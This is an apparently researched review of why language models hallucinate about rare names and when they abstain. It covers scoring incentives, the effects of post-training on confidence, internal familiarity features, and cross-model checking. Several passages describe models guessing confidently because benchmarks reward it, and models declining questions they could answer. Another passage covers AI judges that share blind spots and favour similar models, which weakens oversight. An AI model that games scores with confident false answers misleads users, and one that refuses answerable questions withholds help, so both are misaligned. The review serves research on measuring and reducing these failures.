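A response that counts as abstaining can still contain false statements. Jung and Gonen checked 64 such responses by hand and found false claims about a related subject in 11. For example, a model might say that it has never heard of the Battle for Wagner and then give the wrong date for a real battle.

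### Invented names and rare ones

Jung and Gonen also tested whether models treat invented names like rare real ones. They defined a name as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and common if it appeared at least 500 times. They calculated abstention rates for eight models on four kinds of question about two kinds of name. Across the 64 combinations, abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names, but only 0.322 with those for common names.

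A model that often declines questions about invented names also tends to decline questions about rare real ones, so researchers can use invented names when they can't find enough rare facts to test. But people rated the invented entities as less specific than real ones, and a model may be more likely to reject an odd combination of words than to decline a question about a plausible but unfamiliar name like Joost Hemmelrik.

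The correlation also doesn't show that two models decline the same questions, because it compares only their overall rates. Suppose model A declines 80% of questions about invented names and 75% of those about rare names, while model B declines 30% and 25%. The two rates are perfectly correlated across these models. Out of 100 rare names, A declines 75 and B declines 25. The correlation is the same whether all of B's 25 are among A's 75, none are, or about 19 are, the number expected if the models' decisions were unrelated.

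### Why tests encourage guessing

On most tests, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. A model that is only 5% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.05 points on average by guessing. Suppose two models each know the answers to 39 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 61 and scores 39. The second guesses on all 61 and gets three right, so it scores 42 and ranks higher despite giving 58 wrong answers.

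Kalai and colleagues argue that models still hallucinate after post-training because of this incentive, and that a few special tests for hallucination do little to change it. They propose instead penalising wrong answers in the main tests and telling the model the size of the penalty.

If a wrong answer costs k points, a model with a probability p of being right gets an average of p − k(1 − p) points by answering. This is more than zero, the score for declining, only if:

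> p > k ÷ (1 + k)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, a model should answer if it is more than 50% confident. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, and with 9 points it is 90%.

The AA-Omniscience index subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so a model scores best by answering whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. But the instructions only say that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. A cautious model might reasonably decline to answer when it is 70% sure, so some of the differences between models could come from how they apply a vague instruction. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point, which would lower the threshold to 33%.

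The incentive argument convincingly explains why models guess so much in general, but it is less helpful for explaining why they differ, since all the developers compete on much the same tests. For example, the three models with the lowest hallucination rates at the launch of AA-Omniscience were all from Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience* announcement, 2025). Some developers must have put more effort into teaching their models to decline to answer, even though the usual tests didn't reward it.

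The incentives may now be changing. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists AA-Omniscience as one of the nine tests in the firm's overall ranking of models. If developers had started to respond to penalties for wrong answers, we would expect the large fall in OpenAI's hallucination rate, but not the rise for Claude Opus 5.

### Training on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training examples can also teach a model to guess. Suppose that in one example, a user asks where Joost Hemmelrik was born and the assistant answers "Zutphen". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example teaches it to recall it. If not, the example trains the model to name a town without any basis, and it may learn to do the same for other unfamiliar people.

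For *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues trained a model on question-and-answer pairs and varied how many of the answers were new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions, including ones it could answer before, and the increase was roughly proportional to the number of new facts it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of these additional mistakes, because the model had not yet learned many of the new facts.

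In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, also from 2024, Kang, Wallace and colleagues found that a model's responses to unfamiliar questions tend to resemble the responses to unfamiliar questions in its post-training data. The model gives specific answers if those examples contain specific answers, and tends to respond "I don't know" if they contain that instead.

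This explains the differences between developers better than the incentive argument. Two developers could start with the same pretrained model, and so the same gaps, but train it on different responses to the few thousand example questions it doesn't know the answer to, so that one model would guess and the other would decline. A developer also has to find out what a model doesn't know before writing suitable examples, and the right examples for a small model would make a larger one decline questions it could answer.

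### Confidence after post-training

Even when a model answers instead of declining, its probabilities could show that it is unsure. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training makes these probabilities less useful. They compared five pretrained models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave the word fragments in its answer.

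The pretrained models gave a wrong answer with at least 95% confidence on 38 to 104 questions. The post-trained versions did so on 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. On PopQA, these confident errors were most common for lesser-known entities, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month.

Post-training made the models more confident in both their right and wrong answers. Qwen3-8B's confident correct answers rose from 1,885 to 5,140, while its confident errors rose about 35-fold, from 50 to 1,768. Answers given with at least 95% confidence were right 97% of the time before post-training and 74% of the time afterwards. This is a serious loss of calibration, but a smaller one than the 35-fold rise in confident errors suggests. The post-trained model still gave about 87% of its wrong answers with less than 95% confidence.

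The exact multiples are also unreliable, because the paper contains two sets of figures that differ. For Qwen3-8B, one shows a 35-fold increase in confident errors and the other a 10-fold increase. They also differ on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy. But both show at least a 10-fold increase in confident errors for every pair of models, so the main finding doesn't depend on which set is correct.

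Much of the increase in confident errors after post-training came from the chat format in which these models normally receive questions. When Huang and colleagues repeated the test without that format, the increase shrank by 49% for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. The format therefore mattered more than the changes to the models' parameters for two of the three models, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the parameter changes account for most of the increase. The parameters do matter, since all three models still made at least four times as many confident errors without the chat format as they had before post-training.

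They also followed one model, Tülu 3, whose developers published the versions from each stage of post-training:

| Stage | Confident errors |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 63 |
| After training on example responses | 258 |
| After training on preferences between responses | 621 |
| After rewards for responses that pass an automatic check | 852 |

The errors increased at every stage, so a single faulty step probably wasn't responsible. The last stage rewards correct responses and gives nothing for incorrect ones, much like the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

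The main experiment provides little evidence about whether models would guess or decline if given the choice, because the instructions told them to answer with only a name. It does suggest that post-training makes wrong answers more repeatable. When the researchers asked each question ten more times with some randomness, 68% of the confident errors recurred as the same false name. Two models can't often agree on a wrong answer unless each gives it consistently, but Huang and colleagues did not compare the wrong answers of different models.

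### What caution costs

Telling a model to be more careful can make it more cautious without making it much better at recognising its own mistakes. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues told a model to answer "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. This removed fewer than 6% of the confident errors, but also about 35% of the confident correct answers.

Jung and Gonen found that Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on invented names, but also tended to abstain more than other models on common real ones. Part of their success on invented names therefore seems to come from abstaining more often in general.

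A model may also decline to answer because the question makes declining easy. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) shows that adding "Unknown" to the possible answers leads models to choose it on problems they can solve. The reasons models give for abstaining can also differ from what they can do. Abstention is therefore not reliable evidence that a model lacks a fact.

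Whether a model should guess or admit ignorance depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Per 100 questions on AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more correct answers and about 17 more wrong ones than Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. This might be true for someone who checks every answer, but probably not for someone looking up a drug dose.

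### Whether models decline the same questions

Models can miss the same facts but respond to them very differently, and their overall hallucination rates limit how often they can respond alike. Suppose GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the same hallucination rates on the questions they both missed as they had overall at the launch of AA-Omniscience, with partly correct answers counted as declining. Out of 100 shared misses, GPT-5 would guess on 81 and decline 19, while Haiku would guess on 26 and decline 74. Both could guess on at most 26 questions and both could decline at most 19, so they would respond alike on at most 45. If their decisions were unrelated, they would respond alike on about 35.

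But these rates don't show whether Haiku also declined the 19 questions that GPT-5 declined. If both models can tell which names are unfamiliar, Haiku should have declined nearly all of them. By chance, it would have declined about 14. The published totals are consistent with either number, so we can't tell from them whether the models recognise the same gaps.

Even a complete overlap between the questions two models decline is uninformative if one model declines nearly everything. On questions about events after its training, Llama 3.2 3B declined all but 12 of those it failed. It would therefore have declined almost any of these failed questions that Qwen3 declined, whether or not the two models had anything in common.

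No published study appears to compare abstentions between models question by question. Alansari and Luqman's overlaps cover only false answers, and Li's comparison of wrong answers leaves out refusals. Such a comparison wouldn't be hard to make, because Artificial Analysis has released 600 of the AA-Omniscience questions, and anyone could put them to several models and compare which ones each model declined. The test would need repeated runs of each model, because a model may decline a question once and guess the next time.

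Little evidence also exists on whether models are equally confident about the same questions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess which of several answers a teenager had written, and to state their confidence. Average confidence ranged from 62% to 88% between models, but a model's confidence had little to do with whether it was right. Only Claude Fable 5 was significantly more confident when it was correct, with a correlation of 0.12, and three of the models were more confident when they were wrong. Stated confidence was a better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was correct. The task involved judging writing rather than recalling facts, so the results could be different for rare entities. But if models differ this much in how they use the scale, 80% confidence from one model could mean the same as 65% from another,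 and a comparison would have to look at which questions each model is unsure about relative to its other answers.

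## What models' internal states show about familiar and unfamiliar names

Researchers have found that, in several model families, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer differ between names it has learned about and names it hasn't. A model needs such a difference to decline the right questions. But the difference shows only whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the fact needed to answer.

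### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word fragment as a list of numbers, called *activations*. In Qwen3 1.7B, for example, each list has 2,048 numbers.

The simplest way to read activations is with a *probe*. Researchers collect the activations for names they have labelled known or unknown, then fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. If the totals also separate names left out of the fitting, the activations contain information about familiarity. The usual score, *AUROC*, is the chance that the probe ranks a random known name above a random unknown one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

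A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds patterns in a model's activations without labels. It learns to rebuild each list of activations by adding a few patterns from a very large dictionary. Each pattern is called a *feature*, and researchers work out what it represents from the text that activates it.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information. Researchers test this by *steering*, or adding a multiple of a feature to the activations while the model runs, and checking whether the answer changes. For example, if the activations are (4, 1, 7) and the feature is (2, −1, 0), steering with a strength of 3 changes the activations to (10, −2, 7).

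### Features for known and unknown entities

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for familiarity features in the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

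They then scored each feature by the difference between how often it was active on known names and on unknown ones. A feature active on 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 85 points. They chose the features with the highest minimum score across the four types of entity, to exclude any that worked only for films, for example. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player) and "Turquoise Submarine".

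When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the 2-billion-parameter chat model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, up from only some. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature made refusals slightly less common, and the model invented an answer about Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-entity feature from the model's parameters reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The added patterns were about twice as large as the activations, so the experiments show more clearly what the features can do than how much they normally do.

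The sparse autoencoders learned these features from the base model, before post-training, but the features also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues take this as evidence that post-training used an existing mechanism.

The unknown-entity feature also affects recall. Some parts of the model carry a name's attributes to the position where the model predicts the answer. These parts draw less on unfamiliar names, and strengthening the feature made them draw less on famous names too.

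### A default refusal and its misfire

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One example uses Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him.

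The researchers explain the difference in three steps:

1. The chat format itself activates "can't answer" features, so the model's default is to decline.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and these strengthen the "can't answer" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both of the others. The model then answers "Basketball".

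Strengthening the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But strengthening the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interventions had to be very strong to have an effect, and the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but can't produce the fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model declined to answer.

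The "known answer" features were inactive for Batson but weakly active for Karpathy. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy too. Karpathy's name therefore seems to have been familiar enough to switch off the default refusal. The model then made an obvious guess that another developer's model might also make. This evidence covers one error in one model, so it can't show how many other errors have the same cause.

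### Why half-familiar names should cause the most inventions

A model with this default invents an answer if it recognises the name but lacks the fact. A person's name appears in more documents than their birthplace does, so the model should start to recognise the name before it learns the birthplace. The table uses invented figures and assumes that the model recognises every name whose birthplace it can recall.

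| Mentions of the name | Names recognised | Birthplaces recalled | Questions declined | Answers invented | Invented, as a share of birthplaces not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 40% | 5% | 60% | 35% | 37% |
| 500 | 90% | 35% | 10% | 55% | 85% |
| 50,000 | 100% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

Invented answers are most common for half-familiar people, at 55% of questions. The hallucination rate, in the last column, keeps rising with fame. Such a model would seldom lack a fact about Dante, but when it did, as perhaps with his maternal grandfather's name, it would nearly always invent one.

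The peak in the middle depends on the model declining when it doesn't recognise a name. A model that never declines would invent 100%, 95%, 65% and 10% of the answers in the four rows, so it would invent most often about wholly unknown people.

### Recognition comes before facts

Tests of the Polish Bielik models provide good evidence that models recognise names before they learn facts about them. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four of these models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category contained 42 famous names, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones. The athletes included the footballer Robert Lewandowski, lower-league players, and invented names like "Roman Lewandowicz".

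Probes separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 at every model size. For athletes, they separated famous names from obscure real ones just as well, so they weren't just detecting invented names. They were worse at separating obscure athletes from invented ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, as we would expect if the signal mainly reflects familiarity rather than whether someone exists.

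The same models often got the facts wrong. Brzezinka asked each model five times who each athlete was, and had another model judge the answers about the 42 famous athletes. The smallest Bielik model was correct all five times for none of them, and the largest for 19. A more lenient judge, which allowed for omissions and answers cut off by the length limit, raised these numbers to 6 and 33. Small models often identified the person correctly but added false achievements, such as a world championship that Lewandowski never won.

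Familiarity also poorly predicted which answers about famous athletes would be right. No measure of the activations predicted this reliably across the four models. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate feature in a Gemma chat model that predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was active on text about undisclosed or uncertain things, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

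### Testing the prediction

The Bielik models almost never decline to answer, so they can't show a peak in the middle. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, Brzezinka found two refusals and one hedged answer. The prompt's one-sentence answer format may have discouraged refusals, but Google's Gemma 4 12B often declined given the same prompt.

Of the 42 athletes in each group, Gemma declined all five times for 24 of the invented ones, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones. Many of the "famous" Polish athletes were probably only half-familiar to Gemma, which answered correctly all five times for just 7 of them. It neither consistently declined nor consistently answered correctly for the remaining 28, compared with at most 18 of the invented athletes and 14 of the obscure ones. This fits the prediction, although the 28 could include athletes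 for whom Gemma gave a mixture of refusals and correct answers, and the strict judge also failed some answers because they were cut off.

Sun and colleagues' results from Head-to-Tail partly agree. From their figures, GPT-4's hallucination rate was about 39% for head entities and 20% for tail ones, so it was more likely to make up a fact it didn't know when the entity was better known. Llama 2 declined less selectively, and its rate rose from 36% for head entities to 41% for tail ones. GPT-4's wrong answers, as a share of all questions, didn't peak for entities of middling popularity. But it missed most of the facts about head entities, so many of these entities may have been only half-familiar to it.

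*HalluLens* (2025) tests 13 models on questions from Wikipedia articles, divided into ten groups by how central each article is in Wikipedia's network of links. About 27% of the answers Llama 3.1 405B gave were wrong, and this share hardly changed between groups. It answered more questions correctly when the subjects were better known, so it must have attempted more questions about those subjects and given more wrong answers too, as the prediction implies. GPT-4o declined only 4% of the questions, and its answers were less reliable for obscure subjects. All the subjects had good Wikipedia articles, so none was wholly unknown.

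Errors about familiar names also seem to be more consistent. *DECK* (2026) classifies errors by whether a model repeats the same answer and how confident it is. In all three models, most errors about popular PopQA entities (53–87%) were wrong answers repeated with high confidence. Errors about rare entities were most often answers that changed between tries. The popular sample had only 45 errors, and the difference from less popular entities was statistically clear only for Llama 3 8B.

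Comparing obscure real things with invented ones is a weaker test, because a model may find both equally unfamiliar. *HalluHard* (2026) uses the same question templates for invented and niche real artworks and papers, and suggests that niche items, unlike invented ones, often leave some trace in the training text. GPT-5.2 declined to answer significantly more often when it reasoned first, especially on niche items, so reasoning may reduce the cases where slight familiarity wrongly leads a model to answer.

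Familiarity with a name can't be the only cause of hallucination. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), four models answered questions about 3,000 invented subjects. Their hallucination rates varied with the attribute asked about, even though all the subjects were fictional.

### Why the signal may not affect the answer

A probe can find information in a model's activations that has little effect on what the model writes. Pretraining text rarely contains admissions of ignorance, so a model can learn to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones without learning to answer differently when a prompt contains an unfamiliar one.

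In *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026) tested this on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. They replaced real names with invented ones of a similar background, then searched for a sample of both in The Pile, the source of all of Pythia's training text. Depending on the attribute, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, and the median invented one between zero and two times.

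Probes on models with more than 2 billion parameters separated the real names from the invented ones with an AUROC above 0.9. The philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation implies that an unsure speaker should say something vaguer but true, such as "Australia" instead of a particular city. The models usually gave a specific answer anyway, whether or not the name was real. The larger models also gave a higher probability to a false specific answer than to a true vague one, while the smaller ones did the reverse.

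The Pythia models are base models that nobody has trained to decline to answer, so this doesn't show that chatbots ignore the signal. The Pythia models behaved similarly to Claude 3.5 Haiku when it continued a sentence with "Pickleball".

Training a model to decline connects the signal to the answer, but it works better for some errors than for others. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) divided the wrong answers of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the name and measuring how much the model's prediction changed. *Associated* errors, such as saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, depend heavily on what the model has learned about the name. *Unassociated* errors, such as giving a random city for an unknown Brenda Johnston, do not.

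| Llama 3 8B's answers | Least-viewed entities | Most-viewed entities |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated errors | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated errors | 94% | 34% |

The model's activations during associated errors are much like those during correct answers. When Cheang and colleagues trained the model to decline to answer, it learned to do so for 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

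If a developer could achieve both rates at once, and they applied equally to all entities, errors would fall from 95% to about 18% of questions for the least-viewed entities and from 48% to about 16% for the most-viewed. The hallucination rate would then be 19% for the least-viewed entities and 32% for the most-viewed, rising with familiarity as it did for GPT-4. By this rough calculation, training a model to decline questions could remove most errors about unknown people but leave many about familiar ones.

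### Whether different models have the same signal

These studies cover seven model families: Gemma, Llama, Claude, Bielik, Pythia, Mistral and Qwen. The evidence on Claude comes from a few prompts, and the studies of internal states in the other families used models with at most 12 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

The familiarity signals in Gemma 2, Pythia and Bielik are similar in some respects. In Gemma 2, the best features are in the middle layers. In Pythia, probes work best just before the middle, and in Bielik they work well from about a fifth of the way through. The signal also works across types of entity in Gemma 2 and Bielik.

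The link between internal states and refusals can differ between models. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Qwen3 1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It declined none of the questions about obscure older subjects, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. A recent year in the question therefore seems to prompt this model to decline more than an unfamiliar subject does. Steering its activations towards refusal changed the opening words of most wrong answers, but only about a third became real refusals. Making the model start with those words, without altering its activations, worked equally well.

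The signal in Google's Gemma 4 was weakest for athletes and musicians, the groups whose famous members were most specific to Poland. A name that is familiar to a Polish model can therefore be only partly familiar to Gemma 4.

None of these studies compares familiarity signals name by name across different developers' models. Researchers can't compare the activations directly because each model encodes information differently. They could instead give several models the same list of rare names and check whether a probe for each model ranks the names by familiarity in a similar order. If the rankings agreed, the models would be detecting many of the same gaps, even if one declined to answer and another guessed.

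## Whether a second model can catch the error

Someone who asks a model about an obscure organ builder could check the answer with a second model. The second model will often lack the fact too, so how useful the check is depends largely on whether the two make the same mistake.

### Three models and 100 birthplaces

Suppose three models each get 60 of 100 birthplaces right and guess wrongly on the other 40. We accept an answer if at least two models give it, and otherwise treat the birthplace as unknown.

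| How the models err | Accepted and right | Accepted and wrong | No two models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, with different wrong answers | 65 | 0 | 35 |
| On the same 40 questions, with different wrong answers | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| On the same 40 questions, with the same wrong answers | 60 | 40 | 0 |

In the first row, all three models are right 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time (3 × 0.6² × 0.4), so the majority vote is right about 65% of the time. The vote corrects some errors because the other two models are often right when one is wrong. In the second row, no model can give the 40 missing birthplaces, so the vote can't either, but the models' disagreement reveals every gap. In the third row, the models agree on everything, so comparing their answers can't separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Only an outside source, such as a search tool,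 could supply the missing birthplaces.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) bases its model of voting on the same two factors: how far the questions that are hard for one LLM are also hard for the others, and how strongly the LLMs tend to give the same wrong answer.

Voting can also lose rare facts. If three models each know 10 obscure birthplaces and no two know the same one, they know 30 between them, but no right answer gets two votes. A larger panel can do better by taking the most common answer, if the wrong answers vary. Suppose 3 of 15 models know when a museum opened and the other 12 guess at random among 99 wrong years. Three or more of those guesses will match only about 2% of the time, so the right year nearly always wins. But if four of the 12 make the same obvious guess, they outvote the three that know.

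### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without search tools on 305 four-option questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

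Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. But it would help someone who had to pick a model blindly, because the average model got about 75% right and the vote beat 11 of the 15.

The 98.4% is weak evidence for their further claim that the models collectively know almost every answer. If 15 models guessed blindly and independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

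The 87% also needs to be compared with chance. It seems to be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, random choices would give 67% on a question that two models missed, because the two would choose the same wrong option a third of the time, for a share of 100%, and different ones otherwise, for a share of 50%. The models share errors, but less than the 87% suggests.

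All 15 models missed the same five questions, but none is a clear case of a fact that no model knew. Two had "both" or "none" as the right option, which models tend to avoid. One depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

This was a multiple-choice test on law, not a test of rare entities. The models did much worse when they had to write their own answers. No model's average correctness score was above about 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the legal rules they cited were correct. Voting on written answers might produce fewer majorities for a wrong answer, but fewer of the answers would be correct.

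### When a vote beats its best member

A vote among several models can beat each of them alone if they are about equally good. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) formed teams from 15 models and tested them on 11 sets of questions, most of them multiple-choice. To keep the comparison fair, they used about 40 answers from each team and the same number from each member alone.

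Among 586 teams of strong, closely matched models, the team's vote was on average 1.3% more accurate than its best member, and 92% of teams beat that member. The Colombian vote gave equal weight to models that scored from 58% to 91%, so weaker models could outvote the best one. This probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

Strong models also share many of their remaining errors. For *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on one test, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent models:

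> number of models ÷ (1 + (number of models − 1) × correlation)

For these three, that is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than the average member. Choosing models from different developers didn't help much, since errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different developers and at 0.40 between Google's models. However, the models had only two responses to choose from, so any two that were both wrong had to agree, whereas written answers about rare facts can be wrong in different ways.

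### Agreement on hard science questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* tests whether agreement is a sign of correctness, mainly using repeated answers from one model. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer to a GPQA science question in at least 40 of 50 tries, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

A smaller experiment compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions:

| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Same wrong option expected by chance |
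|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The chance figures allow for each model's preference for particular answer letters. The samples are very small, the result for Opus is not statistically significant, and some entries in the answer key are doubtful.

GPT-4.1 and each Claude model agreed on 22 to 29 of the 46 questions (48–63%). Six to ten of those shared answers were wrong, an error rate between a fifth and just under half. GPT-4.1 alone got about half the questions wrong, so shared answers were somewhat more reliable, but not enough to treat them as confirmed.

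### One model judging another

A second model can also judge an answer instead of producing its own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' written answers to 8,707 exam questions. The judges had no answer key, so they had to rely on what they knew.

Goel and colleagues also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form and measured how much more often two models chose the same option than would be expected from their accuracy alone. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation arose because the more similar models were also more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

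For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen 2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. The judge's percentages were far above these scores, so it probably accepted many wrong answers from both models and also favoured the model from its own family.

A stronger judge may still miss the error. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for more accurate models. Both findings come from multiple-choice tests. When a judge doesn't know a rare fact, such as where Joost Hemmelrik was born, it can only assess whether an answer sounds plausible, so it may accept "Amsterdam" even if that is wrong.

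Developers also use judges to decide which answers to reward during training, which can pass the judge's gaps on to the model being trained. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue (2026) reports 814 training runs that taught models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer closed-book questions or abstain. The judge's knowledge added only about one corrected answer per hundred questions. But one judge wrongly rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model trained with it then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals. Two models trained with the same judge could therefore decline the same questions even if they had learned the answers in pretraining.

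Yue also rewarded models for giving the most common answer among their own earlier attempts, with no judge or answer key. These models earned as much reward as models trained with the answer key, and they kept answering questions about former capitals.

### Disagreement as a warning

Comparing answers from different models is useful for detecting hallucinations only if it works better than asking one model several times. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five open models from different developers. Their baseline took ten answers from one model and measured how much they differed in meaning. Their method took two answers from each of the five models, so it also counted differences between models.

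When the models skipped the 20% of TriviaQA questions with the most uncertain answers, they got 69.0% of the rest right with the baseline and 70.2% with the new method. The gains were larger in a separate test of commercial models on SimpleQA. The AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

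Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models helped most when a model kept repeating the same answer. If a model answers "Amsterdam" every time, asking it again can't expose the error, but another model might say "Deventer". *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) finds that even a weaker second model can improve detection, but proposes consulting it only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. This saves money but misses errors that the first model keeps repeating. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that comparing models will also miss errors if the models have similar training data and therefore similar gaps and guesses.

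The earlier *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) used questioning instead of voting. One model acted as an examiner, asking another follow-up questions about its claim and looking for contradictions. On PopQA, the method scored 85.4 on F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that were wrong with the share of wrong claims that were rejected. The better of two simple baselines scored 65.2, but about 54% of the original claims were wrong, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored about 70. ChatGPT also played both roles in this test, so the result shows the value of follow-up questions more than that of a second model.

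*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on the internal states of several models and applies it to a different one. Detectors trained on raw activations did no better than chance on a new model, with an AUROC of 0.47–0.52. Simple measures of how the activations for different word fragments relate to one another raised this to 0.62–0.67. The full method adds relations between layers and, according to Deng and colleagues, beats existing detectors on models from families it was not trained on. Because it doesn't compare models' answers, a detector of this kind could in principle flag "Amsterdam" even if every model gave that answer.

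### What agreement is worth for a rare fact

The main results of these detection studies cover whole question sets, including PopQA and TriviaQA, so they do not show whether the methods work better or worse for obscure entities. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) tests popularity, but for repeated answers from the same model. On PopQA, a subject's popularity did not explain which hallucinations stayed consistent across those answers (it scored 0.41, where 0.5 is chance). *DECK* found more consistent errors for popular entities, so the evidence is mixed even for a single model.

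The closest test of whether models agree about obscure things used academic references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for them in three databases. A real publication matched 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave, 87.4% of those that two models gave, and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. But repeating the question to one model worked almost as well as adding a second. The match rate was 28.6% for titles that a model gave in only one of three tries and 88.9% for those it gave at least twice.

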